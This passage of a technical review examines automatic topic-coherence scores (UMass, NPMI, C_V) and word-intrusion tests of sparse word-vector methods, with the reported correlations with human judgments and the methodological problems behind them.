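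Aletras and Stevenson thought the UMass score was sensitive to the size of the collection. But Röder and colleagues later compared the same ratings with scores computed from word counts in those collections, and found positive correlations of 0.40 for the newsgroups and 0.51 for genomics. They processed the text differently, added a much smaller constant instead of 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and calculated an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. It isn't clear which difference mattered most. A published correlation for UMass is evidently a poor guide to how another implementation will perform.

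### NPMI and rare words

PMI has no fixed maximum. If two words occur only together, their PMI is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of either, so the rarer they are, the higher it is. Normalized PMI, which Bouma introduced in 2009 for finding fixed word combinations, divides by the negative logarithm of the joint probability:

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i,w_j) = \frac{\text{PMI}(w_i,w_j)}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

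The result is 1 for words that occur only together, 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and −1, in the limit, for words that never occur together. A topic's NPMI score is the sum or average over all pairs of its top words. Averaging NPMI instead of PMI raised the correlation with ratings by 0.03 on each of Aletras and Stevenson's collections.

Lau and colleagues found that raters gave top marks to two topics, "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and "city, county, district, population, town". On a scale from 0 to 1, the topics' PMI scores were 0.61 and 0.34, but their NPMI scores were 0.59 and 0.52. The PMI gap is larger because the second topic's words are much more common. "City" occurred 22 million times in the reference corpus, compared with 1.1 million for "cell".

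Normalisation reduces the advantage of rare words without removing it:

| | Probability of each word | Joint probability | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| Rare words | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 8.5 | 0.86 |
| Rare words, weaker link | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 7.6 | 0.70 |

For the common words, the calculation is log(0.002/0.0001) = log 20 = 3.0, divided by −log 0.002 = 6.2. A window containing one of these words has a 20 per cent chance of containing the other. For the pair in the second row, the chance is 50 per cent, so part of its higher score reflects a stronger association. In the last row, the chance is again 20 per cent, but NPMI is 0.70. If that chance stays fixed, NPMI approaches 1 as the words become rarer.

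Rare words that tend to appear together therefore score high, whether or not a reader knows them. In a comparison by Hoyle and colleagues, the topic "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" had an NPMI of 0.456, while "album, band, music, song, released" had 0.285. Both lists are coherent, but most people need to look up words in the first.

### Automatic intrusion, and topics versus whole models

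Lau and colleagues also automated the intrusion test. They measured how strongly each of the six words was associated with the other five, using PMI or NPMI along with two sums of conditional probabilities. A ranking support vector machine, a program that learns from examples how to put items in order, was trained on these measures to rank the intruder first. Training required no human answers because the experimenter already knows which word is the intruder. Each topic's final score was the program's model precision on that topic.

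They tested this method and four formulas on the topics from the 2009 experiments. At the topic level, they pooled the roughly 900 topics from all nine models on a collection and correlated the automatic scores with the human ones. At the model level, they averaged each model's scores over its topics, then correlated the nine automatic averages with the nine human ones. The counts behind the table come from a large corpus of the same kind of text as the collection, except that the vector score always uses Wikipedia.

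| Automatic score and human measure | Wikipedia, topic level | *New York Times*, topic level | Wikipedia, model level | *New York Times*, model level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic intrusion (with PMI) and human intrusion | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| PMI and ratings | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| NPMI and ratings | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Log conditional probability, as in UMass, and ratings | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
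| Vector similarity and ratings | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Most of the figures rise sharply from the topic level to the model level. An automatic score may overrate one topic and underrate another, but many of these errors cancel when averaged over 50 to 150 topics. PMI on Wikipedia is the exception, at 0.53 and 0.49. Its bias towards rare words is systematic, so averaging doesn't remove it if some models consistently produce topics with rarer words.

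The model-level correlations are also much less certain than they look, because each is calculated from only nine models. Even if the models were independent, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.98, and they weren't independent, since they were three kinds of model at three sizes. One kind, CTM, had done clearly worse than the others with human raters, and detecting a gap like that is easier than ranking two good models. The high correlations give some support for comparing whole models by their average NPMI, but they don't justify discarding a particular topic because its score is low.

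At the topic level, NPMI did slightly better than a single rater, whose correlation with the average of the other raters was 0.62 on Wikipedia and 0.63 on the *New York Times*. For intrusion, Lau and colleagues measured human agreement differently, collecting extra answers and comparing one half of the raters with the other half. That agreement was 0.74 and 0.77, and automatic intrusion seemed to fall short of it. But a group of about ten people is much harder to match than one person, so the results don't show that intrusion is the harder task to automate.

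Pairwise scores are more like ratings than like intrusion tests. Raters gave "business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder" a coherence of 0.94 out of 1 when the intruder was removed. Its model precision was only 0.25, because people picked "loch" instead of the intruder, just as they had picked "taxis" in the topic about legislation. A single stray word like these has little effect on a rating and a limited effect on average NPMI, since one word in a list of ten appears in only 9 of the 45 pairs.

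### The four-part framework and C_V

By 2015, the scores differed in so many details that nobody could tell which details mattered. Röder and colleagues divided a coherence score into four parts that could be exchanged independently:

1. segmentation, which splits the word list into pairs of words or of groups of words;
2. probability estimation, which counts occurrences in documents, paragraphs, sentences or windows;
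3. a confirmation measure, such as PMI, which determines how strongly one half of a pair supports the other;
4. aggregation, which combines the results into one number, usually by taking their mean.

Some of the options came from philosophers who had studied when a set of statements is coherent. "The animal is a bird" and "the animal cannot fly" fit together poorly until someone adds "the animal is a penguin". This suggests that a score should compare larger groups, not just pairs. For scores that used probabilities directly, however, comparing single words worked best. Comparing each word with all the others at once lowered the best average correlation from 0.70 to 0.46.

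In all, Röder and colleagues tested 237,912 combinations and settings against six sets of human ratings. The winner, which they named $C_V$, was a new combination. To compute it for a topic with $N$ top words:

1. Count occurrences in a window of 110 words.
2. Give each word $w_i$ a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ containing its NPMI with every top word, including itself.
3. Add the vectors, and take the cosine between each $\mathbf{v}_i$ and the sum.
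4. Average the cosines:

$$C_V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\ \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_j\Big)$$

The average correlations with human ratings, using Wikipedia counts, were as follows.

| Score | Three sets of ten-word topics | Three sets of five-word topics | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_V$ | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| NPMI, ten-word window | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Vector similarity | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
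| UCI | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| UMass | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

These are topic-level correlations. Searching through so many candidates and reporting the best one tends to exaggerate its advantage. Röder and colleagues repeated the search six times, leaving out one set of ratings each time, and $C_V$ or a close variant always scored highest, so no single set decided the result. But they reported averages over the same five sets used in each search, so they didn't test the winner on new ratings. Many variants of $C_V$ with windows of at least 50 words did almost equally well, which is better evidence that the result wasn't due to chance.

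$C_V$ values are easy to misread. A word's NPMI with itself is 1, so the vectors are always somewhat similar to their sum. If all pairs among ten different words had an NPMI of 0, the value expected by chance, $C_V$ would be $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. If they all had an NPMI of 0.1, $C_V$ would be 0.58, and at 0.3 it would be 0.87. Large differences in NPMI between good topics therefore become small differences in $C_V$. In a 200-topic model of Wikipedia, the highest $C_V$ was 0.94, for a topic beginning "company, sell, corporation", and the lowest was 0.27, for one beginning "mark, paul, heart".

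### Settings that change the score

A larger reference corpus usually helped. On the four collections where Röder and colleagues could try both, the average correlation of $C_V$ was 0.63 with counts from the collection itself and 0.71 with counts from Wikipedia. The newsgroup collection, which had fewer than three million words, gained the most. But on the genomics topics, the correlation of UCI was 0.62 with counts from the genomics papers and only 0.48 with counts from Wikipedia. General text may contain too few examples of specialist terms, or use them in other senses.

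The window size determines which words count as occurring together. A ten-word window mostly captures words in the same phrase or sentence, but a 110-word window can cover a whole paragraph. UCI agreed best with raters at 70 words, seven times the original setting. A longer window also changes all the probabilities, so NPMI values from different window sizes aren't on the same scale.

The number of top words is a third choice, which Lau and Baldwin (2016) called "often overlooked and selected arbitrarily" in *The Sensitivity of Topic Coherence Evaluation to Topic Cardinality*. Five words make only ten pairs, so one unusual pair affects the score more than it would among the 45 pairs that ten words make. This may be why all the scores did worse on the five-word topics, although those topics also came from different collections and raters.

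The constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero can change which model scores higher. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 documents and never with a lower-ranked word. Adding 1 to the count of documents containing both words, as UMass does, gives the pair a score of log(1/1,000) = −6.9. Adding $10^{-12}$ gives −34.5, enough to dominate the average of an otherwise decent topic. Stevens, Kegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring Topic Coherence over many models and many topics*, tried both constants on models of 92,600 *New York Times* articles. With 1, LDA had about the same average coherence as non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates the table of word counts by a product of two non-negative matrices. With $10^{-12}$, NMF's average fell steeply as the number of topics grew.

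The best tenth of NMF's topics were still as coherent as the best tenth of LDA's. NMF had evidently learned good topics along with many bad ones that the larger constant had hidden. Stevens and colleagues also tested singular value decomposition, a factorization that allows negative numbers. Its topics were the least coherent, but it was slightly better than NMF or LDA at classifying articles by newspaper section.

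### From a check to a target

NPMI became the usual way to compare topic models. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence than earlier models. Of these papers, 26 used NPMI and none reported a systematic human evaluation. Only ten stated which reference corpus they had used. Several counted co-occurrence over whole documents, although nobody had compared NPMI computed that way with human judgments.

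$C_V$ also remains in use. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) uses it because it is "supposed to correlate well with human judgments". *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based Embeddings for Topic Coherence* (Ding, Rapaka and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models as a basis for topic modelling, using coherence and a measure of how much topics differ. It concludes that model size hardly mattered. It also describes coherence as "a de-facto objective function when optimizing topic models", since researchers use it to set the number of topics and other options.

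Mimno and colleagues had built co-occurrence into training in 2011. The standard algorithm for LDA goes through the corpus repeatedly and reassigns each word to a topic. Assigning "lifespan" to a topic makes the algorithm more likely to put other occurrences of "lifespan" there. In the new model, it also made the algorithm more likely to put related words there, such as "aging", in proportion to how many documents contained both words. The average UMass score rose, both for all topics and for the ten worst. Held-out likelihood was better than LDA's early in training but worse by the end.

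They recognised that training for a score might make it useless as a measure, so they asked the neurological experts to judge 200 topics from both models without knowing which model had produced them. The UMass score still separated bad topics from the rest about as well as before. The experts called 13.5 per cent of the new model's topics bad, compared with 16.5 per cent of LDA's. With about 100 topics from each model, the difference was only two or three topics and was not statistically significant.

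## Intrusion tests on sparse word vectors, 2012 to 2021

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, applied the intrusion test for topics to word vectors. Each dimension of a word vector gives every word a number. These numbers don't form a probability distribution, but Murphy and colleagues could still rank the vocabulary by them. They took the top five words on a dimension and added an intruder from the bottom half of the same ranking. The intruder also had to be in the top 10 per cent on at least one other dimension so that, as in the 2009 experiments, it would be out of place in the list but prominent elsewhere.

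### Non-negative sparse embedding

They compared their vectors with those from singular value decomposition (SVD), which compresses a table of word counts into a few hundred dimensions, ordered by how much of the table's variation each one captures. In their SVD model, the nearest neighbours of "pear" were all fruits: "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon". But the top words on the dimension where "pear" had its largest value were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search".

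Murphy and colleagues argued that people don't store meanings like this, relying on the same kind of property lists that Subramanian and colleagues later cited. People typically name about 10 to 20 properties for a concrete thing, with little overlap between different kinds of things. Murphy and colleagues concluded that a plausible set of features should contain only positive facts, be varied enough to cover the whole vocabulary, and have few features active for any one word. This is a reason to try sparse, positive vectors, but it doesn't guarantee that their dimensions will match the properties people list.

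The method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), turns these requirements into constraints:

$$\min_{A,D}\ \sum_i\left(\|X_i - A_iD\|_2^2 + \lambda\|A_i\|_1\right) \quad\text{with } A_{ij}\ge 0 \text{ and } \|D_k\|_2^2\le 1$$

$X_i$ holds the corpus statistics of word $i$, $A_i$ is its sparse vector, and $D_k$ is one entry of the dictionary. The limit on the length of $D_k$ prevents the algorithm from cutting the penalty in half simply by halving every number in $A$ and doubling every number in $D$, which would leave their product unchanged.

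Murphy and colleagues applied this method to 35,560 words from a large web corpus. With 1,000 dimensions, the average word had 51 non-zero values. (Their table gives the share of zeros as 99.95 per cent, but 51 non-zero values out of 1,000 makes it 94.9 per cent.) For "motorbike", the strongest dimension listed words such as "bike", "harley" and "biker", and the second listed "canoe", "raft" and "scooter". The fourth listed "attorney", "malpractice" and "lawyer", presumably because of accident claims.

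Murphy and colleagues ran the intrusion test on every dimension of the smaller models and on 300 random dimensions of the largest. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question, at one cent per answer, and the majority answer counted. Random guessing would be correct 17 per cent of the time.

| Dimensions | NNSE, intruder found | SVD, intruder found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 44% |
| 300 | 92% | 46% |
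| 1,000 | 86% | 28% |

NNSE's lead is too large to be sampling error. SVD's score falls with more dimensions because the later ones score worse. SVD orders its dimensions by how much variation they capture, so the 1,000-dimension model contains the 300-dimension one. If the first 300 score 46 per cent and all 1,000 average 28 per cent, the other 700 must average about 20 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. Testing only the dimensions with the most variation would therefore have given the same model a much higher score.

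NNSE was most coherent at 300 dimensions, but it needed about 1,000 to match SVD in predicting people's judgments of word similarity and category.

One of the published questions also shows a weakness in the intruder rule. In "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet", the intruder "quickly" is the only adverb among nouns, so a rater could find it without noticing that the other words are parts of a house. Since the rule doesn't require the intruder to match the other words' part of speech, some dimensions may have passed because their top words shared one.

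### Sparse codes and rotations of existing vectors

NNSE starts from corpus counts. By 2015 most researchers were downloading finished vectors such as GloVe or word2vec. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues made these vectors sparse by minimising the sum of the reconstruction error and penalties described earlier. "Overcomplete" means that the sparse vector is longer than the original. In this case 300 numbers became 3,000, more than 90 per cent of them zero. The main version allows negative values. A second version forbids them and then replaces every non-zero value with 1, so that each dimension becomes a list of words.

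Faruqui and colleagues chose the settings that did best on a word similarity benchmark. Across four sets of input vectors and seven tasks, such as classifying questions and film reviews, the average score rose from 71.0 for the dense vectors to 75.2 for the sparse ones.

Their small intrusion test used the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of the four sets, which made 100 questions for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Each question had four top words and an intruder, chosen by Murphy and colleagues' rule. The three judges found 61, 53 and 56 per cent of the intruders in the dense vectors and 71, 70 and 72 per cent in the sparse ones. The averages, 57 and 71, differ by about two standard errors. All three judges did better on the sparse vectors, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

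Sparse coding loses some of the information in the vectors, but a rotation loses none. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, borrowed a family of rotations from psychologists, who use them to make the factors behind a questionnaire easier to name. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the value of word $i$ on dimension $j$ after the rotation, the best rotation minimises

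$$(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_{j\neq l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_j\sum_{i\neq l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

The first sum is large when words have large values on several dimensions at once, and the second is large when dimensions have large values for many words. The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two sums. Before rotation, one word2vec dimension had the top words "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic". After rotation, one dimension had "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet".

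Park and colleagues had too many conditions to test with people, so they replaced the raters with the ratio of the average distance between the intruder and the top words to the average distance among the top words. A ratio of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out. On word2vec vectors, the ratio was 1.26 before rotation and 1.60 after the best rotation. Rotation doesn't change the distances between words, so the two ratios are comparable. The increase suggests that at least part of the interpretability sparse methods achieve is available without any loss of fit.

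Faruqui's sparse vectors scored only 1.09 on the same ratio, lower than the dense vectors they came from, although human judges had preferred the sparse ones. This is probably because two sparse vectors with many dimensions often share few active ones, so most pairs of words are almost equally far apart. The ratio then stays close to 1 whether or not the top words make sense to a reader. It can compare rotations of one space, but it is a poor substitute for human judgments when the spaces differ.

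### SPINE, a sparse autoencoder for word vectors

SPINE, by Subramanian and colleagues, has the same basic structure as the sparse autoencoders that researchers later trained on transformers. Its 1,000 units correspond to latents, and their activation function is a ReLU capped at 1. Noise added to the input vectors during training discourages the network from relying on small details.

The loss has three terms:

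$$L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\mathbf x}\|\mathbf x-\tilde{\mathbf x}\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_h \max(0,\rho_h-\rho^*)^2}_{\text{average sparsity}} + \lambda_2\underbrace{\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\mathbf x}\sum_h z_h(1-z_h)}_{\text{partial sparsity}}$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of word vectors, $\tilde{\mathbf x}$ is the rebuilt version of $\mathbf x$, $z_h$ is the value of unit $h$ for one word, and $\rho_h$ is the average of $z_h$ over all words. The second term penalises any unit whose average exceeds a target, $\rho^* = 0.15$. This term alone doesn't produce sparse vectors, since a unit could meet the target by taking the value 0.15 for every word. The third term prevents this by penalising values between 0 and 1. A value of 0.15 adds 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.13 to the penalty for each word, whereas values of exactly 0 or 1 add nothing.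 A unit therefore reaches the target average with the smallest penalty by taking the value 1 for 15 per cent of the words and 0 for the rest. Adding the third term made the vectors 22 per cent sparser for GloVe and 67 per cent sparser for word2vec, at a similar reconstruction loss.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried replacing the two sparsity terms with the usual L1 penalty, which led to lower coherence scores for a given reconstruction loss. They pointed out that L1 depends only on total activation, not on how it is spread over the units. The penalty can be the same whether two units share the activation or one has all of it and the other is always off. In SPINE, the unit with all the activation would exceed its target.

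These vectors are less sparse than the name suggests. With 15,000 words and a target of 0.15, a unit can be fully on for 2,250 words without any penalty, but a rater sees only four of them. Because activations are capped at 1, several words can also tie for the highest value, and the choice of the top four is then partly arbitrary.

### The result and the baseline

Each intrusion question had four top words from a dimension and one intruder, again a word ranked in the bottom half of that dimension and the top 10 per cent of another. Subramanian and colleagues sampled 300 dimensions from each sparse model and used all 300 of each dense one. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question. The majority answer was used, or a random one of the three if all disagreed. The six models received 5,400 answers in total.

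| Input vectors | Original | Faruqui's method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so the workers could barely tell GloVe's dimensions from random lists. All three workers chose the same word in nearly half of the questions about SPINE, and in 18 to 28 per cent of those about the other models.

The comparison with Faruqui's method was slightly uneven. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic coherence score from Lau and colleagues' work on topic models, while Faruqui's settings came from a word similarity benchmark, which isn't directly related to coherence. Subramanian and colleagues also limited Faruqui's method to 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE, although Faruqui and colleagues had used 3,000 for the same kinds of input. The human test was still a real check on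 SPINE, since the workers' answers weren't used for tuning. But the gap of 33 to 40 points reflects both the difference between the methods and the difference in what each was tuned for.

### Coherence, reconstruction and one-hot vectors

Subramanian and colleagues found that the SPINE settings with the highest coherence had a high reconstruction loss and produced vectors that worked badly in other programs. They therefore set a limit on reconstruction loss and chose the most coherent setting below it. SPINE's published scores reflect this trade-off, and a different limit would have produced different scores.

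SPINE's effect on task performance depended on the input vectors. With GloVe as input, SPINE's vectors beat the originals on six of seven tasks. They did so on only three with word2vec, the input for which the workers found SPINE's dimensions most coherent. Word similarity scores fell for both, from 66.8 to 64.8 for GloVe and from 68.4 to 62.8 for word2vec. Some of the classification gains may reflect the larger number of features, since classifiers had 1,000 inputs with SPINE's vectors and 300 with the originals.

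The number of units also mattered. With 2,000 or more, coherence and interpretability improved, but performance on the other tasks fell severely. With 500, coherence and interpretability got worse. Subramanian and colleagues gave no figures for these models, but they described the extreme of this trend, in which there are as many units as words and each word has its own unit. Every vector is then a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and thousands of zeros. These vectors are as easy to interpret as possible, since each dimension means exactly one word. But "pear" is as far from "plum" as it is from "parliament", and a program can't apply what it has learned about one word to any other.

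One-hot vectors also show that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful code. If the dictionary contains the original word vectors, the decoder can look up the right one and rebuild it perfectly. In principle, ignoring the added noise, all three terms of SPINE's loss could then be zero. A person could label every unit, but the code would have lost everything the original vectors captured about which words are alike. A readable code can therefore become useless either because it reconstructs the vectors poorly or because its units are so narrow that different words no longer share them.

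One-hot vectors, the extreme case, would score badly on the intrusion test, but only because of tied values. Each dimension has one word with a value of 1 and all the others at 0, so three of the four "top" words would be arbitrary and raters would have to guess. In a slightly less extreme case, each dimension might stand for a handful of near-synonyms or forms of one word, such as "village", "villages", "villager" and "hamlet". Raters would then find nearly every intruder, even though the vectors would be almost as poor as one-hot vectors at connecting different words. A high intrusion score is therefore informative only alongside some measure of how useful the vectors still are.

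### Dictionary entries that are words

In the methods so far, a person has to work out afterwards what each dimension means. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoided this by using a fixed dictionary made of word vectors. It contains the vectors of 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, chosen to be typical of the vocabulary and different from each other, plus 11 vectors for grammatical properties such as being plural. The objective is again reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Each dimension has a name from the start, so each word can be written as an equation. "Carbon", for example, is 0.79 "nitrogen" plus 0.30 "fossil" plus 0.13 "wood" and about twenty smaller or grammatical terms. Templeton later co-authored *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied sparse autoencoders to a transformer.

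The names only hint at what the dimensions represent. In a model that classified film reviews, the dimension "shall" counted in favour of a positive review. The name alone does little to explain this, but the dimension's top words, "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", suggest that it represents a formal tone.

Each question in Templeton's intrusion test showed three Mechanical Turk workers four top words and an intruder. In one condition, the workers also saw the name of the dimension, such as "ant" for "beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants".

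| Vectors | Intruder found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FastText (dense) | 31% | 27–34% |
| Faruqui's method | 77% | 74–80% |
| Word Equations | 80% | 77–83% |
| Word Equations, with hint | 84% | 81–86% |

Without hints, the three-point lead over Faruqui's method could be due to chance. The hint added a statistically significant four points (p = 0.04), which shows that the names generally suit their dimensions. But the hint also gives the workers another related word to compare with the others, and Faruqui's dimensions have no names to use as hints, so the scores of 84 and 77 per cent are not directly comparable.

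In Word Equations, the accuracy lost by using readable sparse vectors depended heavily on the task. On analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", FastText was right 88 per cent of the time, while the sparse vectors, with about 20 non-zero values each, were right 20 per cent of the time. Dense vectors rebuilt from the sparse ones were right only 33 per cent of the time, so much of the loss came from reconstruction error. On film reviews, the sparse vectors did slightly better than FastText, at 86.5 against 85.4 per cent.

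### One method with scores from 22 to 77 per cent

Several studies used Faruqui's method as a baseline, and its scores are hard to reconcile. It scored 71 per cent in its own paper, 28 or 42 in the SPINE paper and 77 in Templeton's. In *SEMIE*, Gupta and Rao (2021) trained word2vec on news articles, on complaints about cars and on answers from an online forum, then applied both Faruqui's method and SPINE. Faruqui's method scored 22, 30 and 34 per cent, and SPINE scored 33, 26 and 24. Neither did well, since guessing would score 20 per cent, and SPINE no longer had its earlier lead of 33 points or more.

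All four studies showed four top words and one intruder to three raters. The table compares the rest.

| | Faruqui and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues | Templeton | Gupta and Rao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | four sets, including GloVe and word2vec | GloVe or word2vec | FastText | word2vec, trained on smaller specialised collections |
| Length of sparse vectors | 500 to 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,030 to 1,390 |
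| Dimensions tested | 25 per set, highest variance | 300 at random | at random | 100 at random |
| Words that could appear | no filter reported | about 15,000 frequent words | lower-case words among the 20,000 most frequent | no filter reported |
| Intruder | bottom half, and top 10% elsewhere | bottom half, and top 10% elsewhere | bottom half | bottom half, and top 10% elsewhere |
| Counting | average of three judges | majority of three | no majority vote reported | apparently single answers |
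| Score of Faruqui's method | 71% | 28%, 42% | 77% | 22%, 30%, 34% |

The input vectors affect the score. In the SPINE paper, replacing GloVe with word2vec raised the score of Faruqui's method by 14 points with the rest of the test unchanged. The number of dimensions probably matters too. The two highest scores come from studies that mostly used 3,000 dimensions, and SPINE also became more readable with more units. Choosing the dimensions with the highest variance may have helped in the 2015 study, as it would have helped SVD in 2012.

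Templeton's filter removed capitalised words, single letters and anything containing a digit or a full stop. FastText keeps capital letters, so the filter excluded most names. The lists that Subramanian and colleagues printed for Faruqui's method contain many items of these kinds, such as "3g", "pp.", "radcliffe" and "bhutan" (the names are in lower case because GloVe ignores capitals). A worker who has never heard of Bhutan may fail a question about Asian countries even though the dimension is coherent.

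Templeton's test did not require the intruder to be prominent on another dimension, which may have made the questions easier, because the intruder could be a word that would look odd in any list. The effect can't have been large for incoherent lists, however, because FastText's dense vectors still scored only 31 per cent.

Taking the majority answer usually raises a score. Suppose each of three raters independently finds the intruder 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four other words at random. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, is then right 72 per cent of the time. Subramanian and colleagues used the majority answer, so their way of counting can't explain why their figures for Faruqui's method are so low, and if anything it makes the gap look smaller.

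No study varied these choices one at a time, so nobody knows how much each one affects the score. Ranking methods by scores from different papers is therefore unsound. NNSE's 92 per cent and Templeton's 80 per cent for Word Equations don't show that either method is more interpretable than SPINE, which scored 75. Correcting for guessing would account only for differences in the number of words shown. Comparisons within a single study are much safer, but they apply only to the baseline as that study configured it. A method that scores poorly with 1,000 dimensions in a competitor's paper may do well with 3,000.

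### The French replications

In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in French with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, more than twenty times the size of SPINE's. They compared their own method, SINr, with SPINE at its original settings. SINr treats words as points in a network, links those that occur together, and divides the network into densely connected communities. Each dimension of a word's vector measures how strongly the word is linked to one community.

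Nineteen master's students in language technology judged 200 dimensions from each model. They saw three top words and an intruder from the bottom 30 per cent. They could mark a word as certainly or probably the intruder, or report that all or none of the words fitted together. SPINE scored 36 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the English study. The two versions of SINr, with about 22,800 and 4,700 dimensions, scored 31 and 35 per cent.

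Prouteau and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to what they considered a more realistic vocabulary. Rare words surely made the task harder, but the students, unlike the English workers, could also decline to commit to an answer. In another 20 per cent of SPINE's cases, they hesitated between the intruder and one other word, and in 19 per cent they saw no connection between any of the words. If they had been forced to choose, they would have been right in about half of the first group and a quarter of the second, which would have brought SPINE to roughly 50 per cent. On that estimate, the answer format accounts for more than a third of the drop. The language, the number of top words and the training corpus had also changed, and the corpus was about 300 times smaller than word2vec's.

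Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, reported the same French experiment, so it doesn't count as a second replication. They also compared SINr's 62 per cent with the 26 per cent for word2vec in the SPINE paper. SINr's figure includes hesitations and lists in which everything seemed to fit, and the two numbers come from different languages, vocabularies, question formats and scoring rules.

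The 2024 paper added a test that none of the intrusion studies had included. Prouteau and colleagues trained each method ten times on the same English texts and measured what share of a word's nearest neighbours changed between runs. The share was between 38 and 50 per cent for word2vec and mostly over 80 per cent for SPINE, while SINr's neighbours changed little. An intrusion test is run on a single trained model, so SPINE could have scored 75 per cent in every run and still have grouped the words differently each time.

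## Coherence scores tested again on people, from 2021

By 2021 many new topic models were neural networks, and their designers relied on NPMI to show that the topics were coherent. But researchers had compared NPMI with human judgments only on older models, mostly LDA and its relatives. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models and found no systematic human evaluation in any of them. They had two reasons to doubt that the earlier results still applied. First, at least one neural model had much higher NPMI values than the topics Lau and colleagues had tested, and nobody knew whether people's judgments still followed the score in that range. Second, many neural models use word vectors, which in effect compress a table of PMI values, so a model could reach a high NPMI by grouping words with similar vectors, even if the groups described the collection badly.

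The published comparisons had other weaknesses. Researchers tuned all the models in only five of the forty papers, and they repeated the training or tested the differences for statistical significance in only eleven.

### One classical model and two neural ones

Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models. Dirichlet-VAE (D-VAE) is an autoencoder, in which one network turns a document's word counts into topic proportions and another rebuilds the counts from them. The embedded topic model (ETM) computes its topics from word vectors. Hoyle's team trained all three on 28,500 Wikipedia articles and 273,100 *New York Times* articles. For each kind of model, they tried 164 settings, excluded models whose topics repeated each other, and kept the one with the highest NPMI. Each model produced 50 topics per collection, for a total of 300 topics for people to judge.

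Some crowdworkers rated a topic's top ten words on the usual three-point scale. Others looked for an intruder mixed in with five of those ten words. Both groups also reported whether they were familiar with the words.

Hoyle and colleagues simulated the experiment to decide how many raters they needed. For the intrusion task, they assumed that people find 85 per cent of the intruders in coherent topics and guess at random in the other topics. If one of two 50-topic models has four fewer coherent topics than the other, its expected accuracy is lower by 4 × (0.85 − 0.17)/50, or about 5.5 percentage points. Detecting this difference 90 per cent of the time takes about 25 raters per topic. A similar simulation for ratings gave 15. With eight raters, as in 2009, an intrusion experiment would detect the difference slightly less than half the time.

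Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how people judge these fifty topics, but does not show whether the same model would produce equally good topics if retrained.

D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI, and LDA came second. On Wikipedia, the average NPMI of the top five words was 0.256 for D-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. The human results were much closer, with every model averaging between 0.7 and 0.8 for accuracy on the intrusion task and between 2.5 and 2.8 for ratings. D-VAE did better than LDA on intrusion but worse on ratings, so human judgments did not favor any one model overall. ETM, the model that uses word vectors, had the lowest NPMI of the three, so the suspected shortcut through word vectors can't explain why NPMI and human judgments disagreed here.

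For individual topics, the rank correlations between automatic and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the score, the task and the reference corpus. Lau and colleagues had found correlations of 0.64 and 0.74 between NPMI and ratings. Part of the drop may be because Hoyle and colleagues selected every model for its high NPMI, which probably left fewer obviously bad topics for the score to detect. But other researchers also choose their models this way, so the lower figures may be more relevant.

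### False differences between models

Hoyle and colleagues estimated how often a researcher who relies on the automatic score would pick the wrong model, which a correlation doesn't show. They pooled the 150 topics from each collection, drew two random sets of 50, and treated them as the output of two models. They then tested whether the sets differed significantly on the automatic score and on the human score, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

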